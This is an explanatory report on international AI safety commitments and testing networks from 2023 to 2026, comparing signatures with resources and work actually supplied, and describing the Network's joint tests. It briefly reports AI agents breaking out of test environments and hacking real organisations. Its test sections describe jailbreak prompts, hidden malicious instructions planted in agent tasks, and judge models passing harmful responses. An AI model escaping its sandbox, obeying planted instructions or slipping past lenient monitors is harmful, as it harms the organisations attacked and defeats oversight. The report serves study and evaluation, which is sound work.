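# Real and nominal participation in international AI safety commitments and joint testing networks

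## What have countries and companies signed?

International AI safety commitments are public statements in which governments, AI companies or both promise to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The main series began in November 2023, when the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, and its latest text dates from November 2026. Ten jurisdictions also belong to a network whose members test AI models together. None of the texts is legally binding. A signature therefore proves only nominal participation, meaning that a party has signed, joined or let others list it. Real participation is what the party then supplies because of the commitment, such as money, staff, computing power, access to models or a change in its own conduct. Comparing the two requires knowing what each text commits a signatory to supply.

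"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that counted in 2023 may not count now. The declaration also covers some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The companies that signed at Seoul six months later kept only the general-purpose part of the definition, so a specialised model for designing proteins, however risky, seems to fall outside their promises.

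A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help a novice develop a biological weapon, or what it tends to do when nobody stops it. Developers run evaluations on their own models. Outside bodies can run them too, but they need the developer's permission to do so before a model's release. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

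An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models or studies their risks. The UK government launched what it calls the world's first, now named the AI Security Institute, and other countries followed. The institutes' names and duties vary. The governments that met at Seoul described them as bodies that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance", so an institute can fit the description without ever testing a model.

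### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The list is headed "The countries represented were", so attending the summit amounted to backing the declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. No later text in the summit series has had the backing of both the United States and China.

For most of the declaration the governments "affirm", "welcome" and "note". They use "resolve" for what they undertake to do, which is to work together, to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" and to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research". Their agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and to build risk-based policies at home, including "relevant public sector capability". A government with an existing science budget could plausibly meet all of this without new spending. No company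 signed. The governments wrote that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing in a separate session at the same summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries, the EU, and industry leaders from firms including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI".

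The same eleven governments met again at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The Australian Government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the general declaration their leaders agreed, in which they "affirm our common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue. The leaders also agreed an annex on safety science, which led to the later testing network.

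That annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is weakly worded. The governments "express our shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, creating evaluations jointly and establishing "shared technical resources". They "articulate our shared ambition" for the network itself. The UK government's press release that day said that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch" the network, but the word "commit" does not appear in the Statement.

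A day later, a larger group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, agreed a further statement. They aimed to define shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, and to have proposals ready before a French summit in early 2025. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, lists all the signatories. They include Mexico and New Zealand but not China, Brazil or Ireland, which were all at Bletchley.

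Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), two from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute and G42), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). It also records additions on 7 February 2025, which the news service MLex (2025) named as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. Other Chinese firms did not sign, but they may still have made commitments elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted that a domestic Chinese set of safety commitments used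 similar language on red-teaming and transparency.

The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains one dated deliverable. Each company undertakes to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models, before the French summit. In that framework it must:

- set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it;
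- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it will do if a model crosses one.

In extreme cases, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to red-team their models, work "toward information sharing", protect model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy) and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

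Each company sets its own thresholds, though, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The clause on outside scrutiny is looser still. Companies will explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. The companies also promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the commitments and to assign "sufficient resources" to them. Each company decides what is sufficient and spends the money internally, so none of it goes into a common pool. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

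The frameworks were due at the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The summit produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the UK and the US refused to sign. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the UK said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The statement is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

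### The Network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent but have no seat of their own, although France, also an EU state, does. Kenya is a member but did not sign the Statement.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), dropping the word "safety". The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a re-focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator, and the interim director of its AI Security Institute said its focus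 would be on "supporting partners" in developing ways to test advanced AI.

That coordinating role is the only specific job assigned in the release. The other members have "committed to re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement, which is hard to check because nobody has published a baseline. The release mentions no subscription, staff quota or minimum number of tests. It credits the Network with exchanging knowledge so that countries can align on good practice.

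### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Two more texts followed in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly. The official version (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

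Press counts vary slightly. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) matches the official list, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries plus the Commission. Other leaders can still join the list, so any total should include a date.

Stanciuc also listed the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as major absentees. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through its Commission) signed the Call, but the Network's other five members, including its coordinator, did not.

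The leaders mostly "call for" action by others. They want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but no company signed. They want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and verify compliance. They also want governments, including their own, to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region of the world can draw on "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". That last request comes closest to a promise of resources, but it leaves open which country would provide the expertise or pay for it. The Call does not create an agency, specify thresholds or set up a testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

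Seven weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a video call with about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads. The call produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which both states and companies signed. The Dutch government's page lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

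Other official lists from the same days differ. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, from the news agency dpa-AFX, cites the French president's office as saying that six states had signed. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK were not among them, though the French list of participants in the call included all three. They may have signed after the French announcement, or the Dutch list may count attendees as signatories, as the Bletchley list did. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan among the first endorsers, which makes late signing more likely. The Canadian list, which the Turkish broadcaster A Haber summarised in *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), has the same six states as the French one, a tenth company (Sakana AI) and four civil society groups. The declaration is open to new signatories,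 and the Dutch page is the fullest official list of states.

The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the call. No official EU representative appeared on the list of participants. Of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments, five signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Canada is the only government to have joined everything in the series, from Bletchley through the Network to Paris.

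The Paris text uses stronger verbs than its predecessors in places. Signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also agree to create a public repository, which "could encompass" testing protocols and results. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and to maintain mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

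The wording on access to models is weaker. Developers will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer can therefore keep its current practice, which on a literal reading could include admitting no outside testers. On joint handling of incidents, the parties recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

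### Principles, conduct and resources

In these texts, a party can endorse a principle, promise to behave in a certain way, or promise to supply something that others can use or that costs a definite amount. Some clauses fit more than one of these kinds. Publishing test results, for example, is conduct, but the results are also a resource for other testers. The table sorts the main clauses by kind.

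| Text | Principle | Conduct | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | AI should be safe and human-centric | Cooperate; build risk-based policies at home | "Support" for a research network |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Safety science needs coordination | Intention to coordinate methods | Shared technical resources "may" follow |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies should develop AI responsibly | Publish a safety framework by a set date; hold back models above the thresholds | "Sufficient resources" inside each company |
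| Network announcement, 2025 | Evaluation should build trust | Share evaluation practice | The UK's work as coordinator |
| Call for Control, 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Coordinate standards; share incident reports | Access to expertise, with no named supplier |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Every actor shares responsibility | Disclose risks; keep a shutdown mechanism; protect whistleblowers | A shared repository of findings |

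Every row has an entry in the right-hand column, but none of the six includes a sum of money, a number of staff, an amount of computing power or a formula for dividing costs among members. The Paris repository is the most tangible item because somebody has to build and host it, but the declaration doesn't specify a host, budget or date for it. Governments do announce sums in other settings. Global News reported that Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before Canada and Cohere both signed in Paris.

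This does not show bad faith. Early declarations often leave money for later, and a group that includes both Sierra Leone and the UK could hardly ask every member for the same contribution. Commitments about conduct can also demand more than financial ones. A company that held back a finished model because it had crossed a threshold would give up far more than any plausible membership fee.

Promises about conduct need someone to check them, but the texts don't specify who should do it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris text, but that without regulators and people to follow up, "it will never work".

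## How can a real contribution be told from a nominal one?

Anyone who wants to check these commitments has to decide what to look for. A government can sign a declaration and do nothing else. It can also pay for a testing team, get useful tests out of it, decide what the team tests, and in the end make a disaster less likely. It helps to treat these as five levels:

- Signature: the party participates nominally.
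- Resources supplied: the party has provided money, staff, computing power, data or access to models.
- Work done: the party has designed or run tests, translated prompts, published a safety framework or held back a model.
- Authority over the work: the party chooses what to test, how to score it and what to publish, and can repeat the test without asking anyone.
- Effect on risk: severe harm has become less likely because of the work.

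A party makes a real contribution if it supplies resources or work that it would not have supplied anyway. Its contribution is separate from its authority, because a party can do a great deal of work that others direct.

Evidence gets scarcer down this list. Signatories want people to see their signatures, so anyone can count them. The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes membership of the AI safety institute network and signatures on joint statements among its indicators. Resources are harder to trace. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that collaboration requires staff time, capacity and possibly money from partners. But an institute that lends two researchers to a joint test for a month probably records their salaries under its ordinary payroll. Work appears in published reports, which may describe a project's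 leaders more fully than its other participants.

Authority is even harder to document because much of it rests on private agreements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides it into design authority (who defines the harms, tasks and scoring) and infrastructure authority (who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access). A member that writes test questions for another member's scoring system has only a limited form of design authority, which the paper calls content authority. Effect on risk is also hard to document, because a catastrophe that does not happen leaves no record. The closest evidence would be a case in which testers found a dangerous capability and the developer fixed it before release.

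A high score on one level does not guarantee a high score on the next. An analysis for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that meeting NATO's former target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence did not show whether a country contributed equally to the alliance's mission.

### Three formulas and an invented example

The delivery ratio compares a party with its own promise:

delivery ratio = amount delivered ÷ amount pledged

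The burden index compares a party with the rest of the group:

burden index = (party's contribution ÷ all contributions) ÷ (party's capacity ÷ the group's capacity)

An index of 1 means that a party's share of the contributions matches its share of the capacity. Additionality concerns the words "because of" in the definition of a real contribution:

additional amount = amount delivered − amount the party would have delivered without the commitment

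Suppose three members, A, B and C, set up a joint testing fund. They pledge 10, 5 and 1 million and deliver 6, 5 and 1 million. A had budgeted 3 of its 6 million before it made the pledge. A has 80% of the group's capacity, B has 15% and C has 5%.

| Member | Pledged | Delivered | Of which new | Delivery ratio | Share of capacity | Burden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 0.63 |
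| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 15% | 2.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 100% | 1 |

The group delivered 12 million of the 16 million it pledged (75%), but only 9 million was new money (56% of pledges). Each member's index is its share of the money delivered divided by its share of the group's capacity. A supplied 6 million (50%) with 80% of the capacity, so its index is about 0.63. B supplied 5 million (42%) with 15% of the capacity, for an index of 2.8, and C supplied 1 million (8%) with 5%, for an index of 1.7. If only new money counts, A's index falls to 0.42.

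A contributed the most cash but has the lowest index. It also pledged too little to begin with. Its 10 million was 63% of the 16 million pledged, so its index would have been 0.78 even if everyone had paid in full. The delivery ratio doesn't measure this. If A had pledged 6 million, its ratio would be 100% and the fund would have the same amount of money. A government that promises little can therefore have a higher delivery ratio than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short.

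If all three members halved their payments, every burden index would stay the same, so an index of 1 doesn't mean that the group is spending enough. The index also doesn't show why a member scores low. A may be unwilling to pay, it may be unable to hire testers quickly enough to spend the money, or it may have agreed to do another job while B does most of this one.

The AI texts specify no sums of money, so they have no financial delivery ratio, but the share of signatories that produced a deliverable with a set deadline can be used instead. METR counted safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul companies, which gives a group ratio of 60%, ignoring lateness and quality.

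### The choice of yardstick

Defence analysts have used the burden index for decades and have found that its results depend heavily on what they count. *Alliance Burdensharing* (Thomas, 1987), a review for the US Congressional Budget Office, examined the Defense Department's figures for 1985. The United States had 48% of the combined GDP of NATO and Japan and 70% of their defence spending, which gave it an index of 1.47 (from unrounded shares). The other NATO members scored 0.74 and Japan 0.21.

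When ground forces were counted instead of spending, the United States dropped to 0.82 and the other NATO members rose to 1.61. The measure of capacity mattered too. In earlier reports the department had tried adjusting for income per head, on the view that rich countries can afford to spend proportionately more. That cut the allies' expected share to 26%, the same as their actual share of spending, so they could be said to be paying their fair share.

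Exchange rates affected the index less than the American share of spending, because they alter both spending and GDP. The American share was 70% at 1985 rates, 62% at 1987 rates and 57% after Thomas adjusted for differences in prices, while the index stayed between 1.42 and 1.58.

The Defense Department later treated an index of 1 as a "fair share" and a gap of more than 20% in either direction as substantial. The department's *Responsibility Sharing Report* (2000) shows that, by that standard, the United States spent substantially more than its share on defence in 1999 and supplied substantially less than its share of multinational reaction forces.

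In *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues (2024) built an index that combines inputs, such as spending on equipment, with outputs, such as overseas deployments. They estimated that the United States carried about 47% of the burden of collective defence in Europe and Asia, which they considered disproportionate but less lopsided than some had claimed. The result of a combined index depends on the weight given to each part, so people can still disagree about which weights to use.

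There is no agreed measure of a country's capacity to contribute to AI testing. GDP is the easiest to obtain, but the number of AI researchers or the amount of computing power in a country might be a better guide. An analyst should choose the measures before seeing the results, and preferably report two or three.

In-kind contributions raise a similar problem because someone has to estimate their monetary value. Thomas estimated that West Germany paid its drafted junior soldiers $1.8 billion a year less than volunteers would have cost. Counting that difference would raise German defence spending from 3.2% to 3.5% of GDP. An analyst could likewise value a seconded AI researcher at the cost of hiring one.

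### Old money and money counted twice

A party relabels money when it presents an existing budget as a contribution to a new commitment, as A did with 3 million in the example. Suppose a government has funded a cybersecurity laboratory for years, then joins a testing network and lists the laboratory's budget as its contribution. The laboratory may do excellent work for the network, but the commitment hasn't added any money.

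Double counting happens when one party reports the same money under two pledges, or when two parties both report it. Suppose C's million was a grant from A, and A had already included it in its 6 million. The fund would then have 11 million instead of 12, and C would have contributed no money of its own. Checking for this requires a list of individual payments, because the totals don't show the overlap.

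Both problems depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Analysts instead use a baseline, such as last year's budget, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. In climate finance, for example, rich countries promised "new and additional" money. CARE's *How much climate finance is ‘new and additional’?* put the additional share at 6% if these countries first had to meet their older aid target, and at 46% if they only had to exceed their aid spending in 2009. *Baseline for trust* (Stadelmann, Roberts and Huq, 2010) proposed projections of business-as-usual aid as a short-term baseline. This comes closer to estimating what would have happened otherwise, but it lets a government argue about the projection.

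A cruder method is to treat the growth in a total budget as the upper limit on new money, so that if a budget has grown by 2 million, no more than 2 million can be new. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmesbei used this method in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?*, taking the whole increase in development finance since 2009 as the limit on new climate money. The limit fails if the budget would otherwise have shrunk, as UNCTAD's *Beyond creative accounting* (2026) acknowledges for countries that were already planning aid cuts. Similarly, if a government had intended to close its AI safety institute but kept it open because of a summit pledge, the institute's whole budget would be additional even though it hadn't grown.

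Conduct also has to be compared with what the participant was doing before it made the commitment. A company that was already red-teaming its models when it promised to do so can keep the promise without changing anything. It is still worth knowing that the company kept its promise, but that is a weak argument for collecting more promises.

### Scoring promises without numbers

Most of the AI commitments are too vague to check by calculation, so researchers turn them into questions they can answer from evidence. They first have to decide what counts as a commitment. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, required a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" to act on an identified target. Much of the Seoul Statement of Intent would probably fail this test.

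The next step is to write a rubric, a set of criteria for each score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company earned a point on the promise to empower trust and safety teams if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Yes-or-no indicators make scoring easier but hide partial progress. The G7 Research Group, which has tracked summit promises for decades, has used a graded scale on which a government that introduces the necessary programmes ranks below one that substantially achieves the target.

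A rubric also needs a code for "not applicable". In the White House study, many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they didn't develop any models that produced them.

Two people can still read the same document differently, so at least two should score it independently. The scorers in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all the authors then discussed the rest until they settled on a score. Raw agreement flatters the coders, though, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, corrects for this:

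kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues did not report kappa, but it can be roughly estimated. About 53% of their final scores were a yes. If each scorer had said yes that often, chance agreement would be 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%. With their observed agreement of 75.6%, kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.5. They called their agreement substantial, but a kappa of 0.5 is commonly labelled only "moderate". Those labels are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, notes. But a quarter of the scores depended on discussion, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

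Training the coders helps. TRIP, a project that classifies journal articles on international relations, began with two test rounds in which all the researchers coded the same sample of 100 articles.

### Missing data and bounds

If a report on a joint test doesn't mention an institute, the institute may have done nothing, or the writer may have left it out. Adan and colleagues therefore enter "none recorded" for such cases and explain that this means unreported, not absent. They also grade their evidence as high if the report states the role, medium if they took the role from a summary, and low if the report doesn't name the institute. Coders using *Coding SVS*, the Political Terror Scale's guide for scoring societal abuses, similarly put an asterisk beside a score when gaps in the data undermine their confidence in it. In extreme cases, they give only the asterisk.

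The one exception is when a party has promised to publish something, because an empty record then shows that it has not done so. A Seoul signatory with no public safety framework has not kept its promise, whatever it does internally.

In other cases an analyst can report two figures. The lower bound counts only what the evidence confirms, and the upper bound adds everything the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose a company meets 15 of 30 indicators, clearly fails 5 and has published nothing relevant to the other 10. Its score is between 50% and 83%. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found too little public evidence, so their scores are roughly lower bounds. They aren't exact lower bounds because the scorers also gave credit for a constructive step when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

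The same method changes the result for the invented fund. The 56% figure assumes that all of B's and C's money was new. If neither has published its earlier budgets, only A's 3 million is known to be new, so the total of new money is between 3 and 9 million, or 19% to 56% of pledges. That range is unsatisfyingly wide, but B's and C's earlier budgets could narrow it, so those are the documents to ask for.

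### Self-reports, documents and inspections

Most figures on contributions come from the contributors. They know their own budgets best, and self-reports are easy to collect, but contributors also choose the definitions. For example, governments reported nearly $137 billion of climate finance for 2024. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion* disputes most of it, partly because so much of the public money was loans. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what to count, which better bookkeeping alone would not settle.

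When outsiders code public documents, they apply the same definitions to every party, and other researchers can repeat the work. The results still depend on what the parties choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, so their study is an independent reading of self-reports. Document coding works reasonably well for signatures and finished work, but much less well for authority. Adan and colleagues could not see private contract terms, and could not tell from the published record whether an institute that ran no models had chosen that role or had no alternative.

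An outside inspector could examine payrolls, computing logs and the budgets that a party drew up before it signed. These records would be the best evidence of who ran the tests and of whether the party did more than it would have done without the commitment. But inspections are expensive, cover few parties at a time and need their consent. An inspector who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on evaluators who depend on a company's infrastructure.

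## Who does the work in the network's joint tests?

The Network has published three joint tests since its founding in November 2024. Their reports give an unusually clear account of who chose the questions, translated them, ran the models and checked the answers. Each time, the institutes said they aimed to improve testing methods, and they played down the scores. The tests are therefore good evidence of who does the work and who has authority, but weak evidence of any effect on risk.

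### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in the weeks before the Network's first meeting. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains school maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 contains reading questions (some of them unanswerable), and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The teams knew that GSM8K and SQuAD were probably too easy to distinguish between models, but they wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same score for the same model.

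At first the teams' results did not match. On GSM8K, Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%. On SQuAD, the UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining the prompt. A nine-point gap for the same model on the same benchmark is a good reason to distrust comparisons between test results from different countries.

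The US institute ran the fourteen-language benchmark alone and found that the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The other seven members gave "input", but the pilot report does not name them or describe what each one did.

### February 2025: ten languages and a hacking test

The next exercise had a multilingual strand, led by Singapore and Japan, and a cybersecurity strand, led by the UK, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network published a summary of the exercise for the Paris summit.

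*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual strand in full. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages used only part of it. The members produced more than 6,000 new translations.

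Singapore's institute set up the test, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. It also ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. Another language model, called the judge model, first decided whether each response was acceptable. Each of the other institutes then had its own reviewers check the responses in one to three languages. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own set-ups.

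Human reviewers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages lagged slightly behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, where the acceptance rate in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili fell to about 50% for at least one model.

The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages. In a typical disagreement, the response opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the judge passed it because of the warning. Some of the disagreement must come from the humans, since most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

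The reviewers also caught errors in the test itself, including one that a lead institute would have had trouble finding alone. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had built for internal use. Cybench produced 800 samples and the French benchmark 130,000. These counts are a poor measure of who contributed more, because a Cybench challenge requires many steps and probably takes far more computing than one French prompt. Japan and South Korea translated the benchmarks. Australia, Singapore, the European Commission and the US gave input and helped with the analysis. No other US role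 in this exercise is on record.

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body outside the network, cites the joint tests' findings on weak jailbreak protections and the judge's errors in Japanese and Telugu.

### July 2025: AI agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls the largest to date. The United States was absent. The exercise tested AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

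For the fraud and leakage strand, the members prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but while carrying them out the agent would encounter a hidden malicious instruction or have to notice a risk the user had overlooked. Translating code was harder than translating questions, because a name changed in a task also had to change in every tool that used it.

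Singapore again ran the main tests on Moonshot. The larger of the two agents passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged about 23%. These rates are far below those for chat in February, though the models and tasks were different. They also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or breaking down partway through. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 46% therefore does not mean that the agent caused harm in the other 54%.

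This time two judge models scored every task. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and about 23% on average. The other disagreed on 23% to 41%, and about 28% on average. For most types of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of the less accurate judge claims support only for English, which may explain part of the disagreement. In most languages the judges were too lenient, for example when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. With judges this unreliable, the pass rates would have been of little use without human annotation, though it looks like a minor role in a list of contributions.

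For the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, which has 79 challenges that are easier than Cybench's. They ran each task ten times, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. Canada, Kenya and South Korea also helped analyse the results.

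### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Adan and colleagues classified the role each member played in all three exercises. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. They ask who controls an evaluation, on what terms others can use its resources, whether it is rigorous and suits the place it covers, and whether an evaluator could choose, run, publish and repeat it without anyone's approval.

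They divide power into design authority, which is deciding how to test, and infrastructure authority, which is controlling the resources for testing. Framework authority, the stronger form of design authority, covers the rules for what counts as harm, which judge model to use and how to analyse the results. Content authority, the weaker form, covers only what a member adds under someone else's rules.

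An evaluator can have design authority without infrastructure authority, or the reverse, and the framework has a name for each combination. A team with neither is in an "extractive collaboration". A team that designs tests but relies on others to run or fund them does "dependent innovation". A team with design authority and at least part of the infrastructure, but few resources to expand or continue, has "constrained independence". A team that runs tests other people wrote does "execution without design", as the EU's AI Office does in the joint exercises.

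Adan and colleagues also applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that controlled the design but relied on others' infrastructure, such as free computing credits that a company could withdraw, never achieved more than partial independence. The only two projects with high independence, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African one on sentiment analysis, controlled both the design and the infrastructure. This result is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues concede, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence.

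Some problems would have remained even with better hardware. A Spanish team did all the analysis for a study of foetal ultrasound that used scans from hospitals in five African countries, even though the study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

The researchers could use the joint exercises to check whether scarce resources in Africa alone explained this pattern. If they did, the Network's wealthy members should hold both kinds of authority, but several do not.

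| Member | Exercises with a documented role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Documented work in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Led fraud and leakage strand; ran its main tests |
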